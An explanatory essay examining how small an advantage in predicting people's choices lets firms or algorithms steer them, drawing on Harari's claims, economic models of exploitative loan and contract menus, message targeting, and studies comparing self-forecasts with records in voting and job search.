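# How Small an Edge in Predicting a Person's Choices Is Enough to Steer Them

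## What a predictive edge is and why its size matters

Shops, streaming services and AI assistants keep records of what people do, and software can use those records to forecast what a person will do next. People also forecast their own behavior, often wrongly. They expect to use the gym, finish the book or cancel the subscription, and then do not. A much-repeated claim is that an algorithm can steer a person without predicting them perfectly, as long as it predicts them better than they predict themselves.

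The best-known source of the claim is Yuval Noah Harari, a historian at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He ends his book *Homo Deus* by asking what will happen to society and politics when algorithms "know us better than we know ourselves", a line quoted in *Better than they know themselves?* (Razinsky, 2023). Razinsky also quotes an earlier prediction by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who said in 2014 that Google would know people better than their partners do, and perhaps better than they know themselves.

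The idea that an algorithm need not be perfect comes from Harari's talks. In a talk at the Carnegie Council, transcribed as *Homo Deus* (Harari and Myers, 2017), Harari said that Amazon's algorithm "will not have to be perfect" for people to hand decisions over to it, only "better than the average human". Five days later, in a talk that The Singju Post transcribed, also as *Homo Deus*, he applied the same benchmark to Google, explaining that its recommendations would have to be consistently better than "the decisions people take for themselves". Both remarks are about trust. For example, drivers who try Google Maps and find that it beats their instincts at junctions stop relying on those instincts.

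Stanford HAI's *Where Is Artificial Intelligence Taking Humanity?* quotes Harari on an algorithm that understands him better than he understands himself and "can therefore manipulate me". Harari (2020) made the same inference in his speech to the World Economic Forum, published as *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full*. In the podcast Talks at Google (2018), he comes close to the full claim that a small predictive edge is enough to steer someone. He says companies and governments may come to understand what happens in his brain "better than I understand it", although they "will never be perfect".

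An algorithm earns trust when its advice turns out well for the people who take it, but it can manipulate them into a choice whether or not that choice benefits them. Harari gives the same reason why both could happen. For most of history, he told the Google audience, nobody could understand a person better than that person did, because only they had direct access to their own thoughts and feelings. Even the KGB, which could follow people everywhere, couldn't understand what they thought and felt. People lose that protection once an outsider has more data and a better theory. Harari presented these outcomes as possibilities, not as a forecast.

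Knowing a person "better" can mean several things, and Razinsky separates some of them: knowing what people want before they do, knowing more about them, knowing them without their own biases, and being able to influence them without their noticing. Razinsky's main objection is that self-understanding differs in kind from anything an algorithm has, so the two can't be compared on one scale. That may well be right about understanding, but the objection is weaker against the claim about steering, because Razinsky grants that algorithmic knowledge can outperform a person's own, and a seller can use a forecast without knowing what it is like to be the customer.

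Taken literally, the claim implies that any lead is enough, however small. If someone predicts their own behaviour correctly 65 times in 100 and a program does so 66 times, the program should already be able to steer them. That is hard to believe, but it isn't obvious how large the lead would have to be, or whether steering needs one at all. A supermarket that puts chocolate beside the till changes what shoppers buy while knowing far less about each of them than they know about themselves. Shoppers who foresee giving in to the chocolate can queue somewhere else, and a lead plausibly takes away that defence.

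### The terms

A *self-forecast* is a person's own prediction of what they will do or choose. "I will cook at home four nights this week" is a self-forecast if the speaker says it on Sunday, but closer to a report if they say it on Friday.

The *predictive edge* is an outside predictor's accuracy minus the person's own accuracy in forecasting the same choices. Suppose someone writes down on Sunday which evenings they will cook that week and gets four of the seven right. If a flatmate makes the same list at the same time and gets six right, the flatmate's edge is two evenings in seven. The edge is negative when the person forecasts better than the predictor. For example, someone who has bought a ticket to Leeds for tomorrow can probably predict whether they will go better than a stranger who doesn't know about the ticket.

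*Retest consistency* is how often a person gives the same answer or makes the same choice when asked again later. A diner who orders the fish in March and again from the same menu in April has been consistent on that choice.

A *means of influence* is anything the predictor can change to affect the choice, such as a contract, a ranking, a reward or a message. The restaurant's owner can reprint the menu, alter the prices or tell the waiters what to recommend. The diner's sister may predict the order just as well, but if she is at home that evening, she has no means of influence.

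*Steering* is changing what a person chooses, in a direction set by someone else. For example, a restaurant owner moves the fish to the top of the menu, and more diners order it. The *steering effect* is the size of that change relative to a control condition. If 30 in 100 diners order fish from the old menu and 36 in 100 order it from the new one, the steering effect is 6 percentage points.

*Manipulation* is steering a person by exploiting their errors or weaknesses rather than by giving them reasons. A waiter who truthfully mentions that the fish came in that morning is giving diners a reason to order it. He is manipulating the host if he offers the expensive wine in a loud voice because he has noticed that the host dreads looking stingy in front of guests. Harari's use of "hacking" is not limited to manipulation; at Davos he counted better healthcare among the good uses of the same power.

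### Seven points at the gym

Suppose 100 people say on Sunday whether they will use a gym in the coming week, and 65 of them are right. On the same Sunday, a model built from past attendance records forecasts what each person will do, and it is right for 72 of them. The model's predictive edge is 72 minus 65, or 7 percentage points.

How much those 7 points matter depends on how many people went. If 28 went and 72 stayed away, then predicting "nobody will go" requires no data about anyone, but is also right 72 times and has the same edge over the self-forecasts as the model. Raw accuracy has this problem whenever most people do the same thing. The share who do it, called the *base rate*, is the accuracy anyone can reach by always guessing what most people do.

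Splitting the results by what people did shows the difference. In the example, all 28 people who went had said they would go, but so had 35 of those who stayed away.

| Forecaster | Right about the 28 who went | Right about the 72 who stayed away | Right overall | Average of the two success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The people themselves | 28 | 37 | 65 | 76% |
| Model using attendance records | 22 | 50 | 72 | 74% |
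| Rule: "nobody will go" | 0 | 72 | 72 | 50% |

The last column gives the two groups equal weight, and on that measure the people score slightly higher than the model. The model's edge over them for the same week of gym visits is therefore plus 7 points or minus 2, depending on which score is used. The blanket rule falls to 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

The 7 points are also a net figure. The model was wrong about 6 people who had forecast their own visits correctly, so it must have been right about at least 13 who had misjudged themselves. Anyone hoping to profit from people's mistakes is interested in those 13, but on Sunday nobody can yet tell them from the other 6, because the model and the person disagree in both groups.

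Yes-or-no forecasts also lose information, because they don't distinguish a near-certainty from a toss-up. A forecaster who gives probabilities can do better if those probabilities match how often the events happen. Such a forecaster is *calibrated*. For example, it rains on about 30% of the days when a calibrated forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain. In one of Harari's examples, Google advises a user to get married "with a probability of 87%". One marriage can't show whether that figure was sound, but if Google gave the same figure to a thousand couples, about 870 of the marriages should go well.

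A forecaster who gives every gym member a 28% chance of going can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing one member from another. Suppose the model instead gives an even chance to the 44 people it marked as likely to go, of whom 22 went, and about an 11% chance to the other 56, of whom 6 went. The model is also calibrated, but it separates members who could go either way from those who are unlikely to go. The Brier score measures this improvement by averaging the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a visit, 0 for none). Lower is better, and the model scores 0.16 against 0.20 for the flat 28% forecast. Raw accuracy misses the improvement because both forecasts get 72 of the 100 members right once their probabilities are converted to yes or no. A fair test of the edge would ask the people, as well as the model, for probabilities.

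### What retest consistency can and cannot tell

Retest consistency, or how often a person gives the same answers when asked again, shows how much of a predictor's error might be due to the person's own wavering. If someone asked the same questions a month later matches their own earlier answers only 80% of the time, a model that matches their answers 75% of the time sounds rather good.

A predictor can match a person's answers more often than the person repeats them, so the figure is not a ceiling. Suppose someone has a settled preference on each of many questions but, through haste or a slip, gives the other answer one time in ten. Two rounds of answers agree when both match the preference or both are slips, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. A predictor that has worked out the settled preference matches any single round 90% of the time, because only one round of slips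 counts against it rather than two.

The link between consistency and predictability is even weaker for later behaviour. Someone who goes to the gym every other week never repeats last week's choice, so their week-to-week consistency is zero, but anyone who knows the pattern can predict them perfectly. Another member may consistently say, every Sunday for a year, that they will go that week, yet their answer will be a poor guide to whether they do.

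### Predicting a choice and predicting a response

Every forecast so far has been about what people will do if left alone. *Response prediction* is predicting how a person's choice would change under a given message, offer or layout. Harari's examples mix the two. A bookshop algorithm that guesses which novel a reader will enjoy forecasts a taste. Luckbox's *A Future Without Free Will*, which repeats the formula for hacking humans that Harari gave at Davos, gives an example of response prediction, in which Coca-Cola learns from algorithms whether a particular viewer will buy after an advertisement with a shirtless man or one with a shirtless woman. Response prediction is also needed in the hypothetical that Harari put to the Carnegie Council, where someone who wanted to decide a US election would need to find 100,000 undecided people in Pennsylvania and know what to say to each of them.

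Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, describe a related gap between the behaviour algorithms predict and the preferences their designers hope to learn from it.

Forecasting a person's choice can be very different from forecasting their response to a message, as the gym example shows. Suppose the owner can text each of the gym's 100 members on Monday morning. Of these, 25 will go with or without the text, and 60 will stay away regardless. Another 12 will go only if they get it, and the last 3, who dislike being nagged, will go only if they don't. Without any texts, 28 members go. Texting everyone raises that to 37, a steering effect of 9 percentage points.

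With a flawless forecast of who will go if left alone, the owner could leave those 28 members off the list and avoid annoying the 3. But the forecast would not distinguish the 12 whom a message would move from the rest of the other 72 members. Nor would it help the owner choose the wording, if some members would respond to encouragement and others to a discount. A response predictor would identify the 12 directly, even if it were very poor at predicting who goes in an ordinary week.

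Response predictions are also harder to check. Each member either gets the message on Monday or does not, and nobody sees what that person would have done that week otherwise. The owner can measure responses for groups by sending messages to a random half of the members and comparing attendance. Passive record-keeping can't measure these responses, even if it produces good forecasts of ordinary behaviour.

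A plain forecast comes close to being enough in one situation, when the forecaster can predict a person's behavior better than that person can. This is also where the predictive edge matters most. Suppose the gym charges 10 euros a visit and can also offer a monthly pass for 40. A customer who expects to come five times will see a saving of 10 euros and take the pass. Based on past records, the owner expects only two visits, which would cost 20 euros at the door. The owner hardly needs a theory of how the customer responds to offers, because the customer's own forecast makes the pass look like a saving. The owner knows that this forecast is wrong and can profit from the error by offering the pass.

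## What formal models say about the smallest sufficient edge

The gym customer who took the monthly pass expected five visits when past records pointed to two. Economists have modeled what a seller can do with much smaller mistakes. In some models, any mistake customers make about themselves is enough to steer them, while in others the seller's gain shrinks with the mistake. The outcome depends largely on how the seller can influence the customer.

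### A loan that exploits a tiny mistake

The strongest result comes from *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control in the Credit Market* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2010). It models a borrower who underestimates how tempted they will be to put off repayment, and lenders who know this.

The model has three periods. The borrower takes out a loan of size c in period 0, then repays q in period 1 and r in period 2. Repaying an amount x lowers the borrower's welfare by k(x), and each extra euro lowers it by more than the one before. In period 0, both repayments are still in the future and count equally, so the borrower's welfare is c − k(q) − k(r).

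In period 1, the borrower multiplies the cost of the later payment by a number β, which is at most 1, so the payment due now feels worse by comparison. With β = 1 there is no self-control problem, and with β = 0.5 the later payment feels half as bad as it did in period 0. When they sign the contract, the borrower also has a belief about β, written β̂ ("beta-hat"). Someone with β̂ = β predicts their own self-control correctly, while someone with β = 0.5 and β̂ = 1 doesn't expect to be tempted at all. *Partial naivety* lies between these cases and means knowing that one has a self-control problem but underestimating its size.

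Lenders compete for the borrower, can raise money at zero interest, and know both β and β̂. Each offers a loan with a menu of repayment plans, and the borrower picks a plan in period 1. Nobody defaults, and the borrower can't switch to another lender halfway through.

For example, let k(x) = x²/2 and β = 0.5. Repaying 1 then has a cost of 0.5, and repaying 2 has a cost of 2. This illustrative cost function relaxes the paper's assumption that even the first cent of repayment hurts (k′(0) > 0). An earlier version of the paper, Heidhues and Kőszegi (2008), allows k′(0) = 0 and reaches the same result.

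Lenders can't fool a borrower who knows that β is 0.5, so competition leads them to offer the loan that suits this borrower best. It is a loan of 2 with a single repayment plan, 1 in period 1 and 1 in period 2. Having a single plan helps because the borrower has no other plan to be tempted by in period 1. The borrower's welfare is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.

Now suppose the borrower believes that β is 0.51. A rival lender can offer a slightly larger loan of 2.1, keep the plan of repaying 1 in each period, and add the option of paying 0.71 in period 1 and 1.41 in period 2. The borrower expects to ignore the extra option and so to repay only 2 on a loan of 2.1. In period 1 they take the extra option, and the lender collects 2.12.

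Other lenders can improve on that offer in the same way, and competition continues until nobody makes a profit. By then the loan has grown to 3, and the menu has two plans:

- a fast plan, which settles the whole debt with one payment of about 1.73 in period 1;
- a slow plan, with a payment of 1 in period 1 and 2 in period 2.

The fast plan is cheaper, since postponing 0.73 of the payment adds 1.27 to the total. In period 1, the fast plan feels like a burden of 1.73²/2 = 1.5, and the slow plan feels like 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5. The two are tied, so the lender can make the borrower prefer the slow plan by reducing the penalty slightly. Heidhues, Köszegi and Murooka, in *Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets*, explain that this tie matters because anyone who overestimates their self-control, by however little, expects to prefer the fast plan. With β̂ = 0.51, the borrower expects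 the slow plan to feel like 0.5 + 0.51 × 2 = 1.52, slightly worse than the fast plan's 1.5.

| Borrower (true β = 0.5) | Loan | Expects to repay | Repays | Expected welfare | Actual welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows β is 0.5 | 2 | 1, then 1 | 1, then 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Believes β is 0.51 | 3 | 1.73 at once | 1, then 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Believes β is 1 | 3 | 1.73 at once | 1, then 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

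The slightly mistaken borrower loses half of their welfare, exactly as much as the borrower who is unaware of the problem. With this cost function, the loss is ½(1/β − 1)² for every β̂ above β, so it depends on how strong the temptation is but not on how badly the borrower misjudges it. With a milder self-control problem of β = 0.8, the loss would be about 0.03.

The lender and the borrower disagree about β by 0.01. People with β = 0.50 and β = 0.51 choose differently only when two plans are almost tied, so on most menus the disagreement wouldn't matter. But the lender writes the menu and can make two plans almost tied. On that menu, the lender always predicts the choice correctly and the borrower never does, which gives the lender a predictive edge of 100 percentage points. A test of the same two parties on everyday choices might find no edge.

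### How precise the lender has to be

The lender needs to know β more precisely than the borrower does. Suppose a lender writes the menu above for β = 0.50, but the borrower's true β is 0.52. The slow plan feels like 0.5 + 0.52 × 2 = 1.54, so the borrower takes the fast plan. That settles a loan of 3 with a payment of 1.73, and the lender loses 1.27.

To guard against small errors in its estimate of β, a lender could make the slow plan attractive enough that everyone with a β up to 0.55 chooses it. But a borrower with β = 0.50 who believes it is 0.51 would then correctly predict choosing the slow plan, so the trick would fail. It would work only on borrowers who believe their β is above 0.55. So the smallest mistake about their own β that a lender can exploit in borrowers is about as large as the lender's uncertainty about it.

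The lender doesn't need to know which borrowers are mistaken about themselves. Heidhues and Kőszegi also consider a group of people who all hold the same belief about their β, where some are right and others have a slightly lower β. They all sign the same contract. Lenders lose money on those who are right, who repay early, and earn it back from the others, who pay the large penalty. The mistaken borrowers are still much worse off, even when their β is very close to what they believe. But these lenders know exactly which two values of β occur in the group and how common each is. That seems a lot to know about people's self-control, so I would not expect real lenders to exploit errors of 0.01.

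### What makes the loss smaller

A borrower who underestimates their own β, believing it is 0.4 when it is 0.5, does just as well as one who knows the truth. The lender could mislead this borrower only by making them expect to repay later than they really will, and that would make the loan less attractive because the borrower already dislikes the idea of repaying late. A lender can therefore predict a pessimistic borrower's behavior much better than the borrower does and still be unable to profit from the advantage.

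Borrowers also lose less when they are unsure of their own self-control. So far the borrower has been certain of a wrong value, which is an odd assumption for someone only slightly mistaken. Heidhues and Kőszegi also allow a spread of beliefs, and find that the loss depends on the probability the borrower assigns to having more self-control than they really have. If the borrower's beliefs are spread evenly around the true value of 0.5, this probability is one half. The second repayment then falls from 2 to 1.33, and the loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.056. If the probability is only 10%, the loss is about 0.001.

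The loss of 0.056 stays the same however narrow the spread is, as long as half of it lies above the truth. This borrower is right about themselves on average, but loses because the lender knows β exactly and they don't.

The size of the penalty matters even more. Suppose a regulator bans large penalties for small delays, so that lenders must charge a single interest rate on whatever the borrower postpones. A well-informed borrower in the example would get a contract that lets them pay 1.5 in period 1 and nothing later, or postpone any part of that at 100% interest. The high rate offsets the temptation to postpone, and they pay 1 in period 1 and 1 later. Under the same contract, a borrower who believes β is 0.51 expects to pay 1.007 and then 0.987, but also ends up paying 1 and then 1. This borrower is as wrong about β as before, but is now only slightly wrong about what they will pay.

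Very naive borrowers can still make mistakes with a single interest rate, so Heidhues and Kőszegi consider adding a cap on the rate. With a cap of zero, welfare in the example is between 0.89 and 0.90 whatever the borrower believes, compared with 0.5 when lenders can offer any menu. But a cap also removes the high rate that well-informed borrowers use to discipline themselves.

The result also requires the borrower to be tempted. Heidhues and Kőszegi consider a borrower who has no self-control problem but mispredicts which repayments they will prefer. Lenders again get this borrower to switch plans unexpectedly, but the new plan is the best one for the borrower, who loses nothing in a competitive market. A monopolist could still use the mistake to charge more.

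Three periods may also exaggerate the harm. Gottlieb and Zhang (2021), in *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents*, extend the model to many periods and show that the welfare loss vanishes as the contract gets longer. In each period the borrower plans to cut back right away, but then takes an option that postpones the cut by one period. Their spending stays smooth until the last period, when the whole cut arrives at once, and one bad period matters less in a long contract. Three of the authors' conclusions limit how reassuring this is:

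- The loss does not vanish if firms don't know how strong the borrower's temptation is.
- It does not vanish if borrowers can sign with several lenders at once, as they can with credit cards.
- If firms have the bargaining power, long contracts are efficient but leave customers worse off than having no contract, and the firms keep the difference.

Citanna, Gottlieb and colleagues (2023) published a *Corrigendum* to the paper. In *Competitive Credit and Present Bias*, Chatterjee and Garrett (2026) still describe the paper's result as approximately efficient timing over long horizons, but they reach a different result when they use another measure of welfare.

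Chatterjee and Garrett also show that a large penalty doesn't prove that the lender knows the borrower better than the borrower does. In their model, a person's patience varies at random from one period to the next. Even if borrowers know the odds exactly, lenders give worse terms to those who turn out to be impatient and want their money early. So an investigator who finds a contract with a large penalty would still need to compare what customers say they expected to do with what they did.

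### When the gain grows with the mistake

Other contract models have no sudden jump. *Contracting with Diversely Naive Agents* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2006) considers a monopolist whose customers' tastes will change after they sign. Customers differ in how likely they think this change is. The monopolist can't observe these beliefs, so it offers a menu of contracts. Customers whose forecasts are accurate enough to meet some cut-off all choose a contract that holds them to their original plan, and the monopolist doesn't exploit them. Among the rest, the monopolist earns more from customers the more they underestimate the likelihood of the change.

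In one example, a casino guest wants to play a slot machine once and would pay up to $6 for it. After the first game, the guest will be willing to pay up to $5 for each of ten more. The casino offers a choice between games at $6 each and a promotion with a free first game and the option to buy ten more for $49.99. A guest who is sure they will stop after one game takes the promotion, then buys the ten games for $49.99.

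A little doubt is enough to protect the guest from this promotion. Suppose that, on arrival, the guest sees no value in the ten extra games. The promotion is then worth $6 to them if they stop after the free game, and minus $43.99 if they don't. It is worth taking only if they are at least 88% sure they will stop. A guest who sees a 15% chance of getting hooked declines it, even though the casino knows the true chance is 100%. The casino would need a different offer to use its large edge over this guest.

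The casino result differs from the loan result because a nearly well-informed casino guest assigns most of the probability to the truth, while the borrower who believes β is 0.51 assigns it none. Heidhues and Kőszegi treat these as opposite extremes and argue that most people who nearly know themselves fall in between. The borrower with evenly spread beliefs, who lost 0.056, is one such case.

A seller can also do less with simpler prices. In a 2004 model by the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier, a firm can charge only a fixed fee and a price per use. According to Eliaz and Spiegler's summary of the main result, the firm sets the price per use below cost for services like gyms, where the effort comes before the benefit, and above cost for leisure goods, where the pleasure comes first. It does this whether or not customers predict their own behaviour correctly. Gym members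 who know they are lazy welcome cheap visits because the low price helps get them to go. Naive members pay in advance for cheap visits and then go less often than they expected.

The sudden jump returns when DellaVigna and Malmendier add a contract that customers can renew. According to Heidhues and Kőszegi, firms then set the renewal fees so that every customer who is even slightly naive mispredicts whether they will renew. Because renewal is a yes-or-no choice, a customer's small error about themselves can again make their prediction entirely wrong.

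### Finding out who is mistaken

A predictor can also help a seller by identifying customers who misjudge their own behavior. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2017), in *Naïveté-Based Discrimination*, describe a bank that charges an account maintenance fee and a fee for each dollar of overdraft. All customers expect to overdraw by the same modest amount, but the naive ones accidentally overdraw by $2 more, for instance because they mistime a bill.

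A higher overdraft fee earns the bank more from these accidents, but it also discourages customers from useful overdrafts, so the bank has to compensate them with a lower maintenance fee. If a share α of the customers in a group are naive, the best overdraft fee for a monopoly bank is 2α per dollar. Compared with having no account, the naive customers lose 4α dollars each, and the others break even.

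Suppose a quarter of a bank's customers are naive and the bank can't tell which ones. It charges 50 cents per dollar of overdraft, and each naive customer loses $1. A weak predictor then lets the bank sort customers into two equal groups, one with 30% naive customers and one with 20%. Each naive customer loses $1.20 in the first group and 80 cents in the second. A perfect predictor would raise the overdraft fee for naive customers to $2 per dollar and their loss to $4 each. The harm has no threshold in this example because each naive customer's loss is proportional to the share of naive customers in their group.

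Competition between banks doesn't remove the harm. In a perfectly competitive market, the account in this example is worth $5.125 to careful customers and $4.125 to naive ones if banks can't tell them apart. If banks can tell them apart perfectly, those values fall to $5 and $3. Careful customers lose because naive customers' accidents no longer subsidise their accounts.

Better sorting can raise total welfare. The 2017 paper also covers mobile phone plans, where careful customers skip useful calls to avoid extra charges. A company that knows who is careful has no reason to impose those charges on them, so perfect sorting maximizes total welfare.

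### Many small wins

In all of these contracts, the seller profits because customers misjudge themselves. In the game matching pennies, a predictor can win without knowing the other player better than they know themselves. Each player secretly chooses heads or tails, and the predictor wins 1 unit if the choices match and loses 1 if they don't.

If a predictor wins one unit for each right guess and loses one for each wrong guess, and guesses right with probability ½ + ε, its average gain per round is (½ + ε) − (½ − ε) = 2ε. With ε = 0.02, the predictor is right 52% of the time and gains an average of 0.04 units per round, or 40 units over 1,000 rounds. If the rounds are independent, the standard deviation of that total is about 32 units, so the predictor still has roughly a one in nine chance of not being ahead after 1,000 rounds.

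The expected total gain grows in proportion to the number of rounds, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. After 10,000 rounds the predictor can expect to be 400 units ahead, with a standard deviation of 100. The rounds could also be spread over many people. A company that plays once against each of a million people needs to be right only 50.1% of the time to expect a gain of 2,000 units, with a standard deviation of 1,000.

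The predictive edge in this game can be strongly negative. Someone who writes down their moves in advance and sticks to them predicts them with 100% accuracy. A predictor who gets 52% of those moves right has an edge of minus 48 points but still wins on average. The predictor only needs to beat chance, which the other player can prevent by choosing each move with a coin toss.

To steer someone, a predictor has to act before the choice and in a way that affects it. Winning at matching pennies doesn't count as steering, because the predictor takes the other player's money without changing what they choose.

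### Choosing the best of several messages

One way to do that is to send each person the message most likely to work on them. Suppose a campaign has k messages that work equally well on average, but individual people respond better to some than to others. Three things determine how much the campaign gains by choosing for each person instead of picking a message at random:

- σ is the spread of individual responses, measured as a standard deviation in percentage points. If σ is 2, a message that raises the chance of a "yes" by 3 points on average typically raises it by between 1 and 5 points for a given person.
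- r is the accuracy of response prediction, measured as the correlation between predicted and actual responses. It is 0 for a useless predictor and 1 for a perfect one.
- m(k) is the average value of the largest of k random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five and 2.51 for a hundred.

If responses follow a normal distribution and are independent across messages, the average gain is r × σ × m(k). The campaign picks the message with the highest predicted response. That prediction is on average m(k) standard deviations above the mean, but because predictions are imperfect, the actual response is on average only r × m(k) standard deviations above the mean. With r = 0.2, σ = 2 percentage points and five messages, the gain is 0.2 × 2 × 1.163, or about 0.47 percentage points.

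| Accuracy of response prediction (r) | 2 messages | 5 messages | 20 messages | 100 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.87 | 2.51 |
| 1 | 1.13 | 2.33 | 3.73 | 5.02 |

The table gives the gain in percentage points when σ is 2. Any accuracy above zero produces a gain, and doubling the accuracy doubles it. Each additional message adds less, so going from 5 messages to 100 only about doubles the gain. In Harari's hypothetical of 100,000 undecided voters in Pennsylvania, a gain of 0.47 points would be about 470 extra votes. That could decide a very close election, although almost none of the voters would have acted differently.

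The formula overstates the gain when messages resemble each other, as real ones often do. Five wordings of the same appeal tend to work on the same people, which leaves less to gain from choosing between them. If responses to any two messages have a correlation of 0.75, the gain is half what the formula gives, assuming the predictor is equally good at forecasting the differences that remain.

The gain is in addition to what the messages achieve without personal data. If one message is clearly better than the others on average, the campaign can identify it with an ordinary experiment and send it to everyone. Personal data helps only to the extent that people differ in which message works best on them, so the size of σ matters as much as the quality of the predictor.

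### A perfect predictor with nothing to change

With a single message, m(1) is zero, so the gain is zero however accurate the predictor is. Similarly, if the law allowed only one repayment plan per loan, lenders would offer the slightly mistaken borrower the same loan of 2 as the well-informed one, and they would gain nothing from knowing β better than the borrower does. In matching pennies, a spectator who foresees every move but can't bet wins nothing.

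A woman could correctly predict every dish her brother orders for a year, while his own morning forecasts are wrong half the time. Her predictive edge over him would be 50 percentage points, but she would not steer his choices at all if she only wrote her predictions in a notebook that nobody else reads.

That changes if she texts him a prediction before he orders. He may order the fish because she has reminded him of it, or the steak to prove her wrong, and she can't tell which from the notebook.

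## Self-forecasts set against records and algorithms

A formal model can assume that a lender knows a borrower's self-control better than the borrower does, but to measure a predictive edge in real life, researchers have to ask people what they will do, find out later what they did, and test how well another predictor does on the same people. Few studies do all three. The most useful ones concern voting and job search, where public bodies keep good records. Studies of gyms, phones and payday loans show how wrong people are on average, but usually don't identify which people were wrong.

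### Who turns out to vote

Most American states release records of who voted in each election, but not whom they voted for. *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, and Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased* (Rogers and Aida, 2013) matched these records to 29,403 interviews. The interviews came from five national surveys before the 2008 presidential election, one survey before New Jersey's 2009 general election and one before Wisconsin's 2011 recall elections for state senators.

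Of the people who said they would vote, 13% did not vote in 2008, 54% did not in New Jersey and 17% did not in Wisconsin. Of those who said they would not vote, 55% voted anyway in 2008, 29% in New Jersey and 40% in Wisconsin. The 55% figure comes from only 201 people, because few respondents in 2008 said outright that they wouldn't vote.

Rogers and Aida compared self-forecasts with past turnout using pseudo-R², a measure of how much a piece of information improves a statistical model's fit. Past turnout scored higher in all three elections, at 10.8% against 4.0% in 2008, 5.5% against 3.5% in New Jersey, and 18.1% against 13.6% in Wisconsin.

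These percentages don't measure an edge, but the paper also gives turnout for each combination of answer and voting history, which is enough to calculate one. The table compares the self-forecasts of everyone who gave a firm yes or no with a rule that uses only the public record. The rule predicts that people will vote if they voted in at least one of the last two comparable elections.

| Election | Self-forecasts right | Rule right | Right if everyone gets the commoner outcome | Edge of the rule | Edge if voters and non-voters count equally |
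|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008, national | 86.9% | 84.5% | 87.1% | −2.4 points | +8.2 points |
| 2009, New Jersey | 52.8% | 63.9% | 57.6% | +11.1 points | +4.0 points |
| 2011, Wisconsin | 81.4% | 81.5% | 80.2% | +0.1 points | +4.4 points |

The rule's edge over people's own forecasts in raw accuracy ranges from slightly negative to 11 points. Turnout among the 2008 respondents was so high that predicting everyone would vote was more accurate than either the rule or the respondents' own forecasts. When voters and non-voters get equal weight, the rule leads in all three elections because it is better at identifying non-voters. In 2008 it identified 30% of them, while only 7% had said they wouldn't vote.

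The 11-point edge in New Jersey is probably larger than the edge for a typical voter. The callers targeted Black and Hispanic citizens who had voted in 2008 but not in 2006, a group whose turnout is hard to predict. They also opened by saying they were calling to encourage people to vote, which made it awkward to say no.

People's forecasts were most reliable when they expected to do what they had done before. Among those who had voted in both previous elections but said they would not vote in the next, 76% voted anyway in 2008 and 82% in Wisconsin.

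### What strangers can hear in a "yes"

A stranger on the phone can sometimes improve on a person's self-forecast. In *Unacquainted callers can predict which citizens will vote*, Rogers, ten Brinke and Carney (2016) studied two telephone campaigns that encouraged people to vote. Callers asked whether the person planned to vote and, after hanging up, rated the chance that the person would, from 0 to 100% in steps of 25.

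The first campaign took place before the same New Jersey election and targeted the same kind of voter as the survey above, so the two results are not fully independent. Callers rated 4,463 people who had said they would vote. Only 47% did, so taking everyone at their word would have been right 47% of the time. A statistical model based on the callers' ratings was right 58.5% of the time, an edge of 11.5 points. But predicting that nobody would vote would have been right 53% of the time, so the model beat the base rate by only 5.5 points.

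The second campaign, before the 2010 election for governor of Texas, covered 3,064 people. Of the 2,049 who said they would vote, 38% did. The model was right for 64.2% of them, an edge of 26 points over their own forecasts but only 2 points over predicting that nobody would vote. The Texas callers also rated people who said no or weren't sure, but those ratings had no detectable relationship with turnout.

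Research assistants listened to recordings of the Texas calls to find out what callers had noticed. People who sounded uncertain or insecure, or who paused before answering, were less likely to vote, and callers rated them lower. Callers also gave lower ratings to people who sounded tense or nervous, although this was unrelated to turnout, and overlooked fillers such as "um", which were related to it. Their ratings still helped predict turnout after the researchers accounted for age, race, gender and past voting, so callers were picking up information that isn't in the voter file.

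Some people who said they would vote may have known they wouldn't. Rogers and colleagues consider this likely, because long pauses and fillers are also signs of lying. A caller who notices a polite lie can predict better than the person's stated answer, but not better than the person's private belief. A seller can exploit a customer's mistaken prediction only if the customer believes it, so part of the edge in these studies would be useless for steering.

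### Finding work

Germany's employment agency asks its caseworkers to judge whether each newly unemployed person will find a job within six months. *Predicting Re-Employment* (van den Berg, Kunaschk and colleagues, 2023) compared these judgements with the jobseekers' own forecasts and with an algorithm's predictions. An independent survey company interviewed 1,158 people roughly four to six weeks after they became unemployed and asked how likely they were, from 0 to 100%, to get a job in the next six months.

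The algorithm was a *random forest*, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, each built from a random part of the data. The researchers trained it on the records of about 29,000 people who had become unemployed a year earlier. The records included each person's age, education, past jobs, earnings and benefits.

The jobseekers were optimistic. Of the whole sample, 48% said they were 100% certain to find work, but 66% of that group did. Overall, 53% of the sample found a job. The table counts a stated probability above 50% as a forecast of finding work.

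| Predictor | Share forecast to find work | Forecasts right |
|---|---|---|
| Jobseekers | 80% | 63.0% |
| Caseworkers | 53% | 59.7% |
| Random forest | 67% | 64.7% |
| Work only if the jobseeker and the random forest both forecast it | 58% | 66.2% |

The random forest scored 1.7 points higher than the jobseekers at predicting who would find work, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size. The caseworkers scored 3.3 points lower than the jobseekers, even though they were almost exactly right about the share of people who would find work.

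The algorithm and the jobseekers made different mistakes. They gave the same yes-or-no forecast for 69 people in 100. For the other 31, one of them had to be right, and the figures imply that the algorithm was right about 16 times and the jobseeker about 15. Always siding with the algorithm would therefore have been wrong in nearly half of these cases.

Correcting for the jobseekers' optimism also removes most of the random forest's small edge. If only answers of 80% or more count as a forecast of finding work, the jobseekers are right 64.8% of the time. The random forest is right 65.5% of the time at its own best cut-off, an edge of 0.7 points. Both cut-offs were chosen using the same people they are scored on, so they might do slightly worse on others.

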